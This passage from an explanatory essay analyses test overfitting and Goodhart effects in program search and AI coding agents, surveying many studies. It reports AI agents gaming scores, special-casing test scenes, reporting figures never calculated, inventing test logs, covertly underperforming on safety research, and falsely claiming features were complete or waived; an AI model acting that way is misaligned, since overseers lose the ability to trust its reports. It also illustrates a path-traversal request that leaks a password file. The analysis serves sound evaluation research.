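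*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a research agent that shows the opposite effect. The agent had to sort items into a hierarchy of clusters, and its score measured how coherent the clusters were. It raised the score by creating more and finer clusters, until the deep levels held single items and the hierarchy was useless. The researchers limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability, but still none of 15 runs, with over 150 iterations in total, met the targets for coherence, purity and cluster size together. They concluded that the conflict lay in the task itself. When a property is part of the score, damage to it doesn't go unnoticed, but somebody still has to decide how much of one property to give up for another.

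### Why the winner looks better than it is

Selection also exaggerates the winner's quality, even when the check is right on average. Suppose each score is the program's true quality plus a random error, which might come from timing the program on a busy computer or from luck in which inputs the developer put in her tests. Suppose also that quality and error both follow bell curves with the same spread.

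If quality and error contribute equally to the differences between scores, the standard deviation of the scores is √2 (about 1.41) times that of true quality. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score lies 2.51 × √2 = 3.55 standard deviations of quality above average. On average, half of this lead is due to quality and half to luck, so the winner's expected true quality is only 1.77 standard deviations above average.

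A developer who reports the winning score therefore claims twice the improvement she got. Picking the winner was still worthwhile, since a random candidate would have been average, and she would have gained only 2.51 even with a perfect measurement. She can get a fair estimate by measuring the winner again, as long as the new measurement doesn't repeat the old error. If the error came from the choice of test inputs, she needs to use new inputs for the second measurement.

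With errors like these, more candidates always help, though each additional one helps less. That changes if a few errors are very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of quality and error for different kinds of error. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality, then among the top scorers a higher score goes with lower quality.

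Suppose one candidate in 100 triggers a fault in the scoring script and receives an enormous score, although its true quality is average. The last column of the table shows the effect on the winner.

| Candidates | Winning score, ordinary errors | Winner's true quality, ordinary errors | Winner's true quality, faulty script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.65 |
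| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

With the faulty script, the winner's quality peaks somewhere between 20 and 25 candidates. Beyond that, the risk that an extra candidate triggers the fault and wins with only average quality outweighs the small improvement expected from adding it. Among 1,000 candidates, at least one almost certainly triggers the fault, so selecting with the script is about as good as choosing at random.

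The AI company Sakana AI ran into a fault of this kind with a system that searched for faster kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* that the claimed speed-ups were 10 to 100 times, but that some of the kernels were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. When a search produces a hundredfold speed-up, it makes sense to check the timing script before trusting the result.

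### Goodhart's law

These effects are forms of Goodhart's law, which is usually taken to mean that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

The winner's overestimate is the regressional form. It arises whenever a measure is inexact, and no choice of measure avoids it completely. In the extremal form, a relationship that holds among ordinary cases breaks down among extreme ones. For example, a shorter program is often easier to read than a longer one, but the shortest of 6,000 candidates may be unreadable.

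In the causal form, a change raises the measure without affecting the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model that scores answers may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by those scores then produces longer answers that are no better. A check that counted comments in code would have the same weakness.

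In the adversarial form, somebody with different goals exploits the measure. *Scaling Laws* considered the models of 2022 too weak to do this, but said that later models might well become capable of it.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category in this classification is too broad to be useful, and that the regressional one hardly seems to be what the original law was about. The distinction still matters for software because only the adversarial form requires an agent with its own goals. Code that exploits a test is therefore not enough to show that anything tried to cheat.

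### GenProg's patches

The best early evidence comes from GenProg, a bug-repair program that predates the era of language models. It deleted statements or copied them from elsewhere in the buggy program, ran the tests, and kept the variants that passed the most. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in large programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined all 414 patches reported for GenProg. Only 110 gave the right output on the tests that GenProg had used to accept them. Many of the test scripts didn't check the output. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 scripts checked only whether the program ended without reporting an error. Of the 110 patches, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion or as making the program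 leave a function early. GenProg had correctly repaired two of the 105 defects.

Deletion succeeded because the tests had gaps. Typically, one test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used. Removing the feature made that test pass without causing any others to fail, so the program scored higher without it.

In libtiff, the feature was a safety check against numbers too large for the memory reserved for them. The check was badly written and rejected valid input, which made a test fail. No test contained input that the check should reject. GenProg's patches removed the check, which reopened a known vulnerability from 2006 that let a remote attacker run code on the victim's computer. Selection had penalised a security property, although nobody intended to make the program less secure.

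Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality. It found correct patches for three defects and patches that passed the tests for 27, compared with two and 18 for GenProg. They also repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. After a second round of added tests, GenProg produced no patches, because the better tests ruled out its wrong patches but did not enable it to write correct ones.

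Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the effect in a more controlled way in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for a course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests, one written by the instructor from the specification and one produced mainly by a tool that traced every branch of a model solution. They had GenProg and a similar tool repair the programs using one set, then tested the patches on the other. A patch shows test overfitting if it passes the tests used to develop it but fails other valid tests of the same behaviour.

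The repair tools' patches often overfitted, and more so when the tests used for the repair covered less of the program's behaviour. If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break other behaviour as to fix it. Tests written by the instructor led to better patches than automatically generated tests. Students also overfitted when they repaired their own programs, although they could see only how many tests passed, not what the tests were. The tools did no worse than the students. These were beginners' programs of about 20 lines, so the rates are weak evidence about professional software. But the students' results show that people also overfit when their main guide is the number of passing tests.

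### Evolved creatures and circuits

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects similar stories from researchers who use evolutionary search. In one experiment, GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains no numbers out of order. In another, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which the scoring script gave full marks to every candidate. The computer artist Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk, and measured their average speed over ten seconds. The search found tall, rigid creatures that fell over.

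In each case, small random changes led to the shortcut more easily than to the behaviour the researchers wanted. Lehman and colleagues think this is common because experts leave out of the score any requirement that seems too obvious to mention. For example, one search for a lens system produced a design that beat earlier ones by a factor of two but included a lens more than 20 metres thick.

The stories cannot be used to estimate how often such things happen, because the organisers asked for anecdotes and chose the best of 90 submissions. The stories also include successes, such as GenProg, which did repair programs once the researchers had closed the loopholes in its scoring. But a group of physicists searching for new arrangements of carbon atoms received a solution that put every atom in the same place. They corrected their model, then ended the collaboration when the next solution broke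 another law of physics.

Evolution can also produce a working design that nobody can easily explain. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit directly on a reconfigurable chip, scoring each candidate by how well it told two tones apart. The resulting circuit was very efficient, but some of its cells had no visible connection to the parts that produced the output, and the circuit still performed worse when Thompson held those cells at a fixed value.

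Every measurement was made on real hardware, so the search could use physical peculiarities of the chip that a designer would normally avoid. The score did not depend on whether a circuit worked on a second chip, so selection did not favour circuits that would. A retrospective in Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* 25 years later suggests that changes to the method could have produced circuits that work across devices and conditions, and notes that evolved hardware has still not found a mainstream use.

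### Regehr's boundary

The computer scientist John Regehr responded to a 2009 paper on repairing programs by evolution in his blog post *Should Software Evolve?*, where he proposed a rule for when such methods are appropriate. The method reminded him of students who change their code more or less at random until the tests pass. At best, they end up with a fragile program, full of special cases, that fails on inputs the tests don't cover.

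Regehr first considered allowing evolution only in software that isn't critical, but he rejected the idea. A car engine is critical, yet a search could safely find its best valve timings, because engineers can measure the result. He decided that people may evolve a black box if they can verify from outside that it is correct, but should not evolve logic that other people have to understand, analyse and maintain. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, has examples of both. Search can choose the order in which the compiler applies its optimisations, since a bad order only makes programs slower. Repairs to the compiler's logic are the second kind, because they depend on all the logic around them. Regehr promised a public apology and beer if anyone could get five evolved patches accepted into the leading open-source compilers.

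One reader objected that the boundary was vague, because if a program's job is to write a patch that the maintainers will accept, anyone can verify the result from outside by sending it to them. Regehr conceded that his terms were vague but still thought that maintaining software takes judgement. Another reader offered a sharper distinction, that a large sample of tests predicts how an engine will perform because it meets a fairly stable range of conditions, whereas an attacker chooses inputs after seeing the program.

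Many of AlphaEvolve's published successes fall on the permitted side of Regehr's line. Google can directly measure how much computing capacity a scheduling rule recovers, or how well a cache rule works. Deep rewrites of a company's training pipeline are harder to place, because the new pipeline may run twice as fast but engineers will have to change it later.

Part of Regehr's comparison applies less well to language models. *The artificial life lesson*, an essay by a developer of software that adapts to its users, argues that a model can read what a program is for and judge whether a change serves that purpose, which random mutation cannot do. This is a good reason to expect fewer absurd results than GenProg produced. But the essay offers no measurements, and its author sells products based on the idea.

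### Three explanations for a misleading pass

A program may pass its tests without doing what the developer wanted because the tests are bad, because the program fits them by accident, or because an agent has deliberately gamed them. More than one of these causes can apply to the same program, but they require different evidence and remedies.

A test is bad if it accepts programs that plainly don't do the job. Anyone can show that a test has this flaw by writing such a program and running the test on it, and it can be fixed by writing a better test.

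Accidental fit happens when the process keeps whatever raises the score, without any intention to deceive. GenProg's patches are an example, because they come from random edits. Held-out tests can reveal the poor fit but not its cause.

Deliberate gaming means that an agent could tell what the developer wanted and knowingly took a shortcut. The finished code alone can't show this, because a blind search might have produced the same lines. Evidence has to come from how the agent worked, such as its recorded reasoning or an attempt to conceal the shortcut. Better tests may be less effective against such an agent, because it can look for ways around them.

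### A game port that fits the screen

In *Hunting Zombies* (July 2026), the computer scientist David Bau examined two entries in a contest in which coding agents translate NetHack, a dungeon game with some 443,000 lines of code, into JavaScript. The contest replays 88 recorded games, half of them visible to contestants, and compares the screen with the original after every keystroke. It also tracks calls to the random number generator, which provides the game's dice rolls.

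Xeophon, an entry written by a Codex agent, led the contest's category for agents. In one public recording, a knight's pony bites a zombie and kills it. Bau found that Xeophon's code handles this scene with a special case for saddled ponies. The program rolls the dice for damage, as the original does, but ignores the result. It then displays a message that the zombie is destroyed and removes it, although the zombie still has both of its hit points, the game's measure of health. In the original, the bite reduces the zombie's hit points to zero and the victory raises the pony's maximum from seven to eight, but in Xeophon the pony's maximum stays at seven.

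The code reproduces the recorded screens and dice rolls but not the rules of combat. Bau found this passage because he knew where to look. The agent had produced about 130,000 lines in five weeks, or roughly 3,500 per active day, more than anyone could review carefully.

The scores suggest that the problem went beyond one fight. Xeophon's score was nearly perfect on the public games and much lower on the secret ones, which is what test overfitting looks like. Bau does not show how much the pony code itself lowered the score. He explains the code only by saying that it passes the test, and his account does not establish that the agent meant to deceive anyone. The agent had the original source code and could in principle have worked out the right rules, but an agent that repairs one wrong screen after another can end up with such code without planning to cheat.

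Owen Lockwood's competing entry, lockwo, came fourth but lost far less of its score on the secret games. Lockwood had modified the original game to record facts that the screen doesn't show, such as every monster's position and hit points. After every keystroke, a tool compared these records with his own version. It stopped at the first difference and pointed the agent to the relevant part of the original code. This tool would have flagged the removal of a healthy zombie as an error immediately.

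In one secret game, Xeophon's version placed a monster three squares from its correct position. The monster stayed in the dark for 60 keystrokes, so the screens matched and the contest's check didn't detect the mistake. Lockwood's version had the position right throughout. This is good evidence that measuring hidden facts can make selection act on them, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the tool, because Lockwood also divided the work according to the original program's functions and blocked changes that made earlier results worse. Xeophon's version still did better on the contest's own measure.

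### Fluid dynamics without a grid

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, September 2026) reports a clear example of a bad test in its own benchmark. One task was to write a program that simulates fluid flow. Such a program normally divides space into a grid and calculates how the fluid moves from cell to cell. The agents received a specification and three worked examples, and a hidden program graded the results.

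One agent wrote a 134-line program with no grid. The specification included formulas that give the exact answer for the special cases in the task, and the program just evaluated them. The program also had to report its divergence, which shows whether fluid is wrongly appearing or disappearing in the simulation and should be zero. It always reported zero without calculating the divergence.

At first, the program failed because it had given one of its outputs the wrong name. When the researchers corrected the name in a copy and left the calculations unchanged, the copy passed every check. The grader had relied on the divergence that the program reported, when it should have calculated it from the flow. Liu and colleagues had taken this precaution in another task, where the grader measured the length of a circuit's wiring from the finished layout.

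The experiment shows that the test was bad but, as the researchers say, not that the agent was gaming it. An agent that finds exact formulas in its instructions may reasonably use them, though reporting a figure it never calculated is harder to defend. The three strongest models wrote real simulations of 477 to 1,560 lines, although the test did not require them. This supports the view that capable models often do the intended task even when less would pass the check. Martin Rinard, who worked with Qi on the GenProg analysis, likewise reports no test gaming in an AI-written compiler.

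Faulty checks can also reject good programs. Of the 28 defects that Liu and colleagues found in their graders, 24 made the graders reject correct work and only two made them accept wrong work. One of those two was a rule that gave full marks for passing at least 90% of the cases, so a circuit design could pass even though the grader had proved that one of its 13 circuits was wrong. Wrong rejections are probably easier to notice, because people have a reason to investigate a surprising failure, so the true split may be less lopsided.

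### Evidence about intent

Some agent behaviour is harder to blame on a bad test. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, the language model sometimes invented logs of successful tests that it had never run. Zhang and colleagues treat this as hallucination, while Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes it as the system hacking its reward. Both accounts come from the same project, and we cannot tell from the invented logs alone which is right.

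In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. This is stronger evidence that a model can covertly underperform than any finished program could provide, but it is limited to safety research and does not show that agents routinely game tests in ordinary software development.

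## Measured error rates in code that passed its tests

Researchers measure how often incorrect code passes its tests by taking programs that one check has accepted, applying a stricter check, and recording the share that fails. The result depends on how good the stricter check is, and several research groups have found faults in theirs.

### Patches that passed a generated test

A bug report rarely comes with a test, so many repair systems have a language model write one. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable such tests are, using 449 problems from SWE-bench Verified. For each problem, the repair system Agentless wrote a patch (a change to the existing code), and a second tool, using the same model, wrote a test from the problem report and the old code. A patch counted as wrong if it passed the generated test but failed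 the project's hidden tests or broke something that had worked before.

Of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed the generated tests, 50 (21.8%) were wrong. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) were wrong. Overall, 51% of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches were correct, compared with 78% of those that passed. But the tests also rejected 50 correct patches.

The researchers then ran a repair loop on the 220 patches that had failed, letting the model revise the patch or the test for up to 15 rounds. After the loop, 22 patches passed, but 14 of them were wrong, which raised the overall error rate to 25.5%. For GPT-4o, the rate rose to 35.9%. One of the eight correct patches had already been correct before the loop, and the loop broke two other correct patches, so the net gain was five problems out of 220.

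Patches that passed late were much less reliable than those that passed early. The probability argument predicts this, since the remaining problems are harder, but the loop also let the model fit its patches to the test. When Ahmed and colleagues hid the test and told the model only whether each patch passed, fewer did, and 13 of the 18 that passed were still wrong.

In one example from Django, a framework for building websites, the administration page displayed stored data in Python's notation, with single quotes, instead of the standard JSON format. The generated test checked one simple value. The revised patch converted values to JSON and displayed the placeholder for an empty field whenever the conversion failed. The hidden test included a value that has no JSON form, which the page had to show in Python's notation to pass. Under this patch, an administrator would have seen an empty field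 where there was data.

The error rate may also depend on the agent's design. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) examined logs from runs of Agentless and SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of finding the fault, writing patches and testing them, while SWE-agent lets the model decide which command to run next. Patches that passed the agent's own test but failed the real tests made up 4–5% of Agentless's patches and 17–26% of SWE-agent's.

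The researchers say the fixed sequence makes testing more reliable. However, they calculated the rate over all patches, not just those that passed the agent's test, so a system whose own tests rarely pass would also get a low rate. For the same reason, the 4–5% does not contradict the 21.8% that Ahmed and colleagues found for patches from Agentless. All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or early 2025 and are much weaker than current ones.

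### Stronger tests for the leading agents

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed the official tests of SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from the 30 highest-scoring systems at the end of 2025. GPT-5 then wrote tests for patch-related lines that no existing test ran. It also wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, then wrote tests to catch them.

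The additional tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%. The leading system dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Two of the researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and classified 47 as wrong in their logic and 35 as incomplete fixes. In one case, Django had to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The official test used a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they failed to convert other kinds of value to text.

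Stricter tests can easily reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues found that for 53 of the 500 problems, their new tests required details of the reference solution that a correct patch could have handled differently. They corrected these tests. Excluding the 53 problems instead reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%.

Shen and Zhang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, give a reason to lower the estimate further. They used 55 Django patches that the stronger tests had rejected. For 32 of these, the problem report may not require the behaviour that the failed test checks. If the same proportion held for all 2,184 patches, which nobody has checked, only about 8% of the accepted patches would be clearly wrong.

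That is close to an older estimate. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems were wrong, and another in which a manual review of 251 patches written by a GPT-4 agent found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed. For agents up to the end of 2025, plausible readings of the evidence on this benchmark range from 8% to 20%.

### Agents of late 2026

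Two studies from autumn 2026 tested current models, and both compared the agent's own tests with hidden ones. In November, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) published *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, which tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model worked through 5,600 requests drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects, in sequences of 20 that built on the model's own earlier code. The projects' developers had written the hidden tests.

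The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Of the submissions that had passed the agent's own tests, 8.3% failed the hidden tests for that request, ranging from 3.8% to 12.2% across models. Of all submissions, 8.6% failed the hidden tests. Passing the agent's own tests therefore multiplied the odds that a submission was correct by only about 1.04, compared with 10 in the worked example of the probability argument. Of the submissions that failed the hidden tests, 59% had passed the agent's own tests.

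This means that the final pass gave an observer almost no additional information. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to agents testing what they wrote instead of what the request asked for. The earlier testing may still have been useful, because the agents used its results to repair their code.

Some of the failures were due to the hidden tests. A language model examined 4,787 failed requests, including those where the agent had broken something that worked before. A second model reran the doubtful cases and attributed 795 of the failures, about one in six, to a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. No person checked the models' labels, so they give only a rough idea of how far 8.3% overstates the true rate.

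*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) found a much higher error rate. Ten agents, again including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, developed software features in successive stages, across projects in four programming languages. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, the code also passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time.

Part of the difference comes from earlier mistakes, since an agent that gets the first stage wrong builds the second on top of it. But the agents failed 37.3% of the first stages, where no earlier mistake was possible. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, failed 16.4% of them. Faulty tasks are a less likely explanation here than in some other benchmarks, because the researchers reviewed the tasks by hand and excluded seven defective ones.

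These two studies do not provide a single error rate for current agents. One rate is more than five times the other, and only four of the ten models appear in both studies. The projects, languages, specifications and hidden tests also differ, and neither research group varied them separately.

### What project maintainers would merge

In March 2026, researchers published a study comparing test results, which measure how code behaves, with the judgement of maintainers, who also have to work with the code. Four active maintainers of three Python projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 problems. Of these pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The code came from five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each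 pull request or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. The researchers treated 68% as the best achievable score, so a model with 34% of its code accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even with it, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the tests.

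The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some code did not solve the reported problem, some solved it but broke other parts of the project, and some worked but was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing code that did not do its basic job. Claude 4 Opus failed the automated tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the quality of much of the additional passing code was too low to merge. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Anthropic models in that respect.

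Maintainers can refuse to merge working code because of its style, so a refusal does not prove a defect. Nearly a third of the human-written code that had already been merged failed the same review. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison, counting code as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being merged. About 85% of the human code met this lower standard. The models' scores were still roughly half of their test scores, so missing finishing touches alone do not explain the gap. The maintainers may also have accepted code with latent defects, because they reviewed it without their usual automatic checks.

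The agents were also at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and received no comments, whereas a human contributor normally revises a pull request until the maintainer is satisfied. The researchers do not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the standard, and they expect better instructions to solve many of the quality problems. However, the maintainers did not penalise the agents for omitting new tests, which they would normally expect from a contributor.

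The results may also not generalise, because the study covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects and the problems were old. A maintainer might also have recognised some of the human code. The models' test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than their scores with maintainers, but this difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included only the leading model of each period.

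### Wrong programs written by people

People also write wrong programs that pass good tests. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (August 2026), Xie, Xie and colleagues audited 20,375 programs that people had submitted to AtCoder, a programming contest site, and that had passed its official tests. For each of 106 problems, a coding agent received the problem statement and one correct solution. It then wrote up to 50 inputs that might expose a wrong program, without seeing the official tests or the audited programs.

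To tell wrong programs from wrong tests, the researchers took the expected output from the agreement of eight accepted solutions and used a separate program to confirm that each input obeyed the rules of the problem. Of 729 reproducible errors that Codex appeared to find, they still had to withdraw 125 because a vote among 80 accepted programs contradicted the original eight. Nearly all of the 125 were on a single problem. Another 15 were harmless rounding differences.

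That left 589 wrong programs, or 2.9% of the sample. Five agents, working separately, each found between 514 and 597. Together they found 906, or 4.4%. This is a minimum, since there may be errors that none of them found. People rechecked 203 of the findings and overturned none.

Used alone, the official tests still caught more of the programs with faulty logic that AtCoder had originally rejected, at 93.6% compared with 91.9–93.2% for the agents' tests. The two sets caught partly different errors, so a team gains more by using both than by replacing the official tests with the agents' tests.

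At least one in 23 accepted programs was wrong, even though the problems had exact specifications and specialists had written the official tests. These figures cannot be used to compare human and AI programmers, because no AI agent entered the contests.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Benchmarks can overstate or understate a model's ability. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, after finding that the older benchmark no longer gave a useful signal. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew the recommendation.

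In OpenAI's review, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's tasks as suspicious. Agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, confirmed that 200 of them were broken, while experienced software engineers, five to a task, found 249. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so valid solutions failed. Others checked too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions passed. The engineers considered weak coverage the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, more than double the agents' figure of 4.1%.

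Overly strict tests seem to be common. Aggarwal (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to look for them and flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks with known answers, the models caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. When Aggarwal relaxed the flagged tests, 61% of 2,186 failed patches passed. Some of those patches may be wrong, because relaxed tests are also easier for bad patches to pass. In the March study, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that the tests had rejected and would have accepted a patch on only one of 27 problems.

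Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured both kinds of error in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. They accepted a suspected error only if they could reproduce it by running code. To show that a test was too strict, an agent had to write a different patch that followed the instructions and still failed. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that was too strict. On one task, a small model failed all eight attempts, then succeeded on seven of eight after the researchers added one sentence stating the missing requirement.

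The researchers counted a passing patch as wrong only if they found an input on which it broke behavior that the original code and the reference solution shared. They found such an input for 26.1% of 1,854 passing patches from a small model with 9 billion parameters. They could not classify another 37.3%, so the true error rate may be higher. It could also be lower, because when two of the researchers manually checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, one judged only 10 of them wrong and the other 12.

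A test that is too strict lowers an agent's score. Under resampling, it also makes an accepted program more likely to be wrong. Training an agent on such tests rewards it for guessing details that nobody asked for.

### Ten Linux utilities

The best evidence in favour of AI-written code comes from *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, a September 2026 paper by Shafique, Miller and Heymann of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They used coding agents running mainly on Claude Opus 4.8 to rebuild ten standard Linux programs, including cat, which prints files; grep, which searches text; dash, which runs typed commands; and make, which builds software from source code. The largest had nearly 20,000 lines.

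The agents worked from the user manuals and could not read or run the original programs, though the model may have seen their code in training. Separate agents drew up a list of features and tests, designed the program, wrote it in C, compared it with the manual and searched it for security faults. If an audit found a problem, the program went back to the agent that wrote it.

The researchers then compared the resulting programs with the latest human-written versions by fuzz testing, which runs a program on large numbers of random or mutated inputs to find crashes and hangs. One set of tests used 4,280 random inputs of up to 100 megabytes, and a second used AFL++, a tool that tracks which parts of a program each input reaches and varies the inputs that reach new parts. The agents were not allowed to use fuzz testing during development, so they could not tune the programs to it. The researchers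 traced each failure to its cause and counted each cause once per version.

| Version | Crashes | Hangs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| AI-written | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The AI-written versions had no more failures than the human ones in any of the ten programs. The AI-written code totaled about 66,000 lines and the human code about 72,000, so size does not explain the result. However, seven of the 19 human failures were in one program, the file-transfer tool tnftp, and with counts this small, the ratio of almost four human failures to each AI failure is only approximate.

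The human-written code had many of the classic memory errors of C, such as reading past the end of an array. Both crashes in the AI-written programs came from older libraries that the human versions also used. The AI-written code had three hangs, and the human-written code had four. Shafique and colleagues say that the AI-written code was more likely to hang, but this is true only as a share of its failures.

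The agents themselves caused one of the three. The AI-written ptx, which produces an index of the words in a text, used a slow method that took about ten minutes on a 100-megabyte file, while the human version took 15 seconds. The researchers had told the agents to avoid needlessly slow methods.

Fuzz testing detects crashes and hangs but not wrong answers, so a program can do well by handling fewer kinds of input. The human-written dash crashed on an unusual nested command, while the AI-written version did not support that construction and reported an error. The AI-written tnftp avoided one crash because it silently discards characters outside the basic English set, which the human-written version accepts. Both responses are safer than a crash, but discarding characters does not make tnftp more reliable for a user who types accented letters.

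### What the agents' own tests missed

During the development of these programs, a person decided what a program should do when the manual was unclear, sometimes by running the same input through the original program. People also tested the programs by hand, and the agents had to pass a program's public test suite where one was available. Shafique and colleagues conclude that the agents' progress reports were unreliable. The agents declared unfinished features complete, and sometimes skipped a feature, claiming that somebody had waived it when nobody had.

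The AI-written version of `less`, which displays text one screen at a time, accepted 11 command-line options but ignored them. The defect remained after four rounds of auditing, and 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some of the tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option had any effect.

The tests for make missed more serious problems. The program passed all of the agent-written tests and went through more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers discovered this by using it on real software, including the Linux kernel and 17 other packages such as PostgreSQL and OpenSSL. Adding the missing features and fixing the errors took about another week.

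Extra audits did help with smaller faults. Later rounds found errors that earlier ones had missed, and one audit of grep reversed a mistaken correction from the previous round. But the agents that wrote the tests and those that audited the program all worked from the same manual and feature list, and none of them tried to build a large program.

### Why the rates differ

The studies of accepted code differ in what the code had passed and in what counted as wrong.

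| Who wrote the code | What it had passed | What counted as wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Ahmed and colleagues) | A generated test | Failing the project's tests | 21.8% |
| 30 leading systems of 2025 (Yu and colleagues) | The project's tests | Failing added tests | 15–20% |
| A small model (Zhang and colleagues) | The project's tests | A confirmed counterexample | 26.1% |
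| Ten models of late 2026 (Cuadron and Gupta) | The agent's own tests | Failing hidden tests | 8.3% |
| Ten agents of late 2026 (Wang and colleagues) | The agent's own tests | Failing hidden tests | 47.3% |
| Five models of 2024–2025 (March 2026 study) | The project's tests | A maintainer would not merge it | About 50%, adjusted |
| Human contestants (Xie and colleagues) | Official contest tests | A confirmed counterexample | At least 4.4% |

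The tasks changed along with the models, so the table is not a ranking, and the 8.3% does not show that agents have become more than twice as reliable since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though they may well have. Most of the studies also have no human programmers doing the same work. The maintainers' study includes human code, but its researchers warn against comparing it directly with the agents' code, because the human patches had already been reviewed and revised.

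The studies agree more closely on which tests are reliable. An agent that misreads a request can repeat the mistake when it tests its own program. This is consistent with the tiny effect of a clean test run in Cuadron and Gupta's data and with the ignored options in `less`. The AtCoder agents were testing programs they had not written and had a correct solution to work from, and they found hundreds of errors that specialists had missed. Agents wrote the tests in both cases, so the advantage seems to come from the tests' independence.

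The Wisconsin results are compatible with the high error rates found elsewhere for two reasons. First, fuzz testing would miss most of the faults that Yu and colleagues found in accepted patches, because wrong logic and incomplete fixes usually produce a wrong answer rather than a crash. Second, make had already built the Linux kernel before the researchers fuzzed it. A team that merges code because it passes its agents' own tests is accepting something comparable to the earlier version of make, which had also passed every test its agents wrote.

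## Security flaws in working code

Functional tests are poorly suited to finding vulnerabilities, the defects that an attacker can exploit, because they check that a program does what its users want on the inputs they are likely to send. Attackers look for inputs that nobody expected. A program can therefore pass every functional test and work for years without a complaint, yet still expose its data to anyone who sends the right request.

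### Two functions that pass the same tests

Suppose the web shop lets customers download product manuals. A function receives a file name, looks in the folder of manuals and returns the file. One agent's program joins the folder and the name into a path and opens the file at that path. A second agent's program first works out where the path leads and refuses any file outside the folder. The tests request three manuals, a missing file and a file with a space in its name, and both programs pass.

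In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder". If someone requests "../settings/database.txt", the first program returns the file with the shop's database password, and the second refuses. Customers don't type such names, so replaying a million past requests would probably not reveal the difference, but an attacker who knows the trick can get the file every time.

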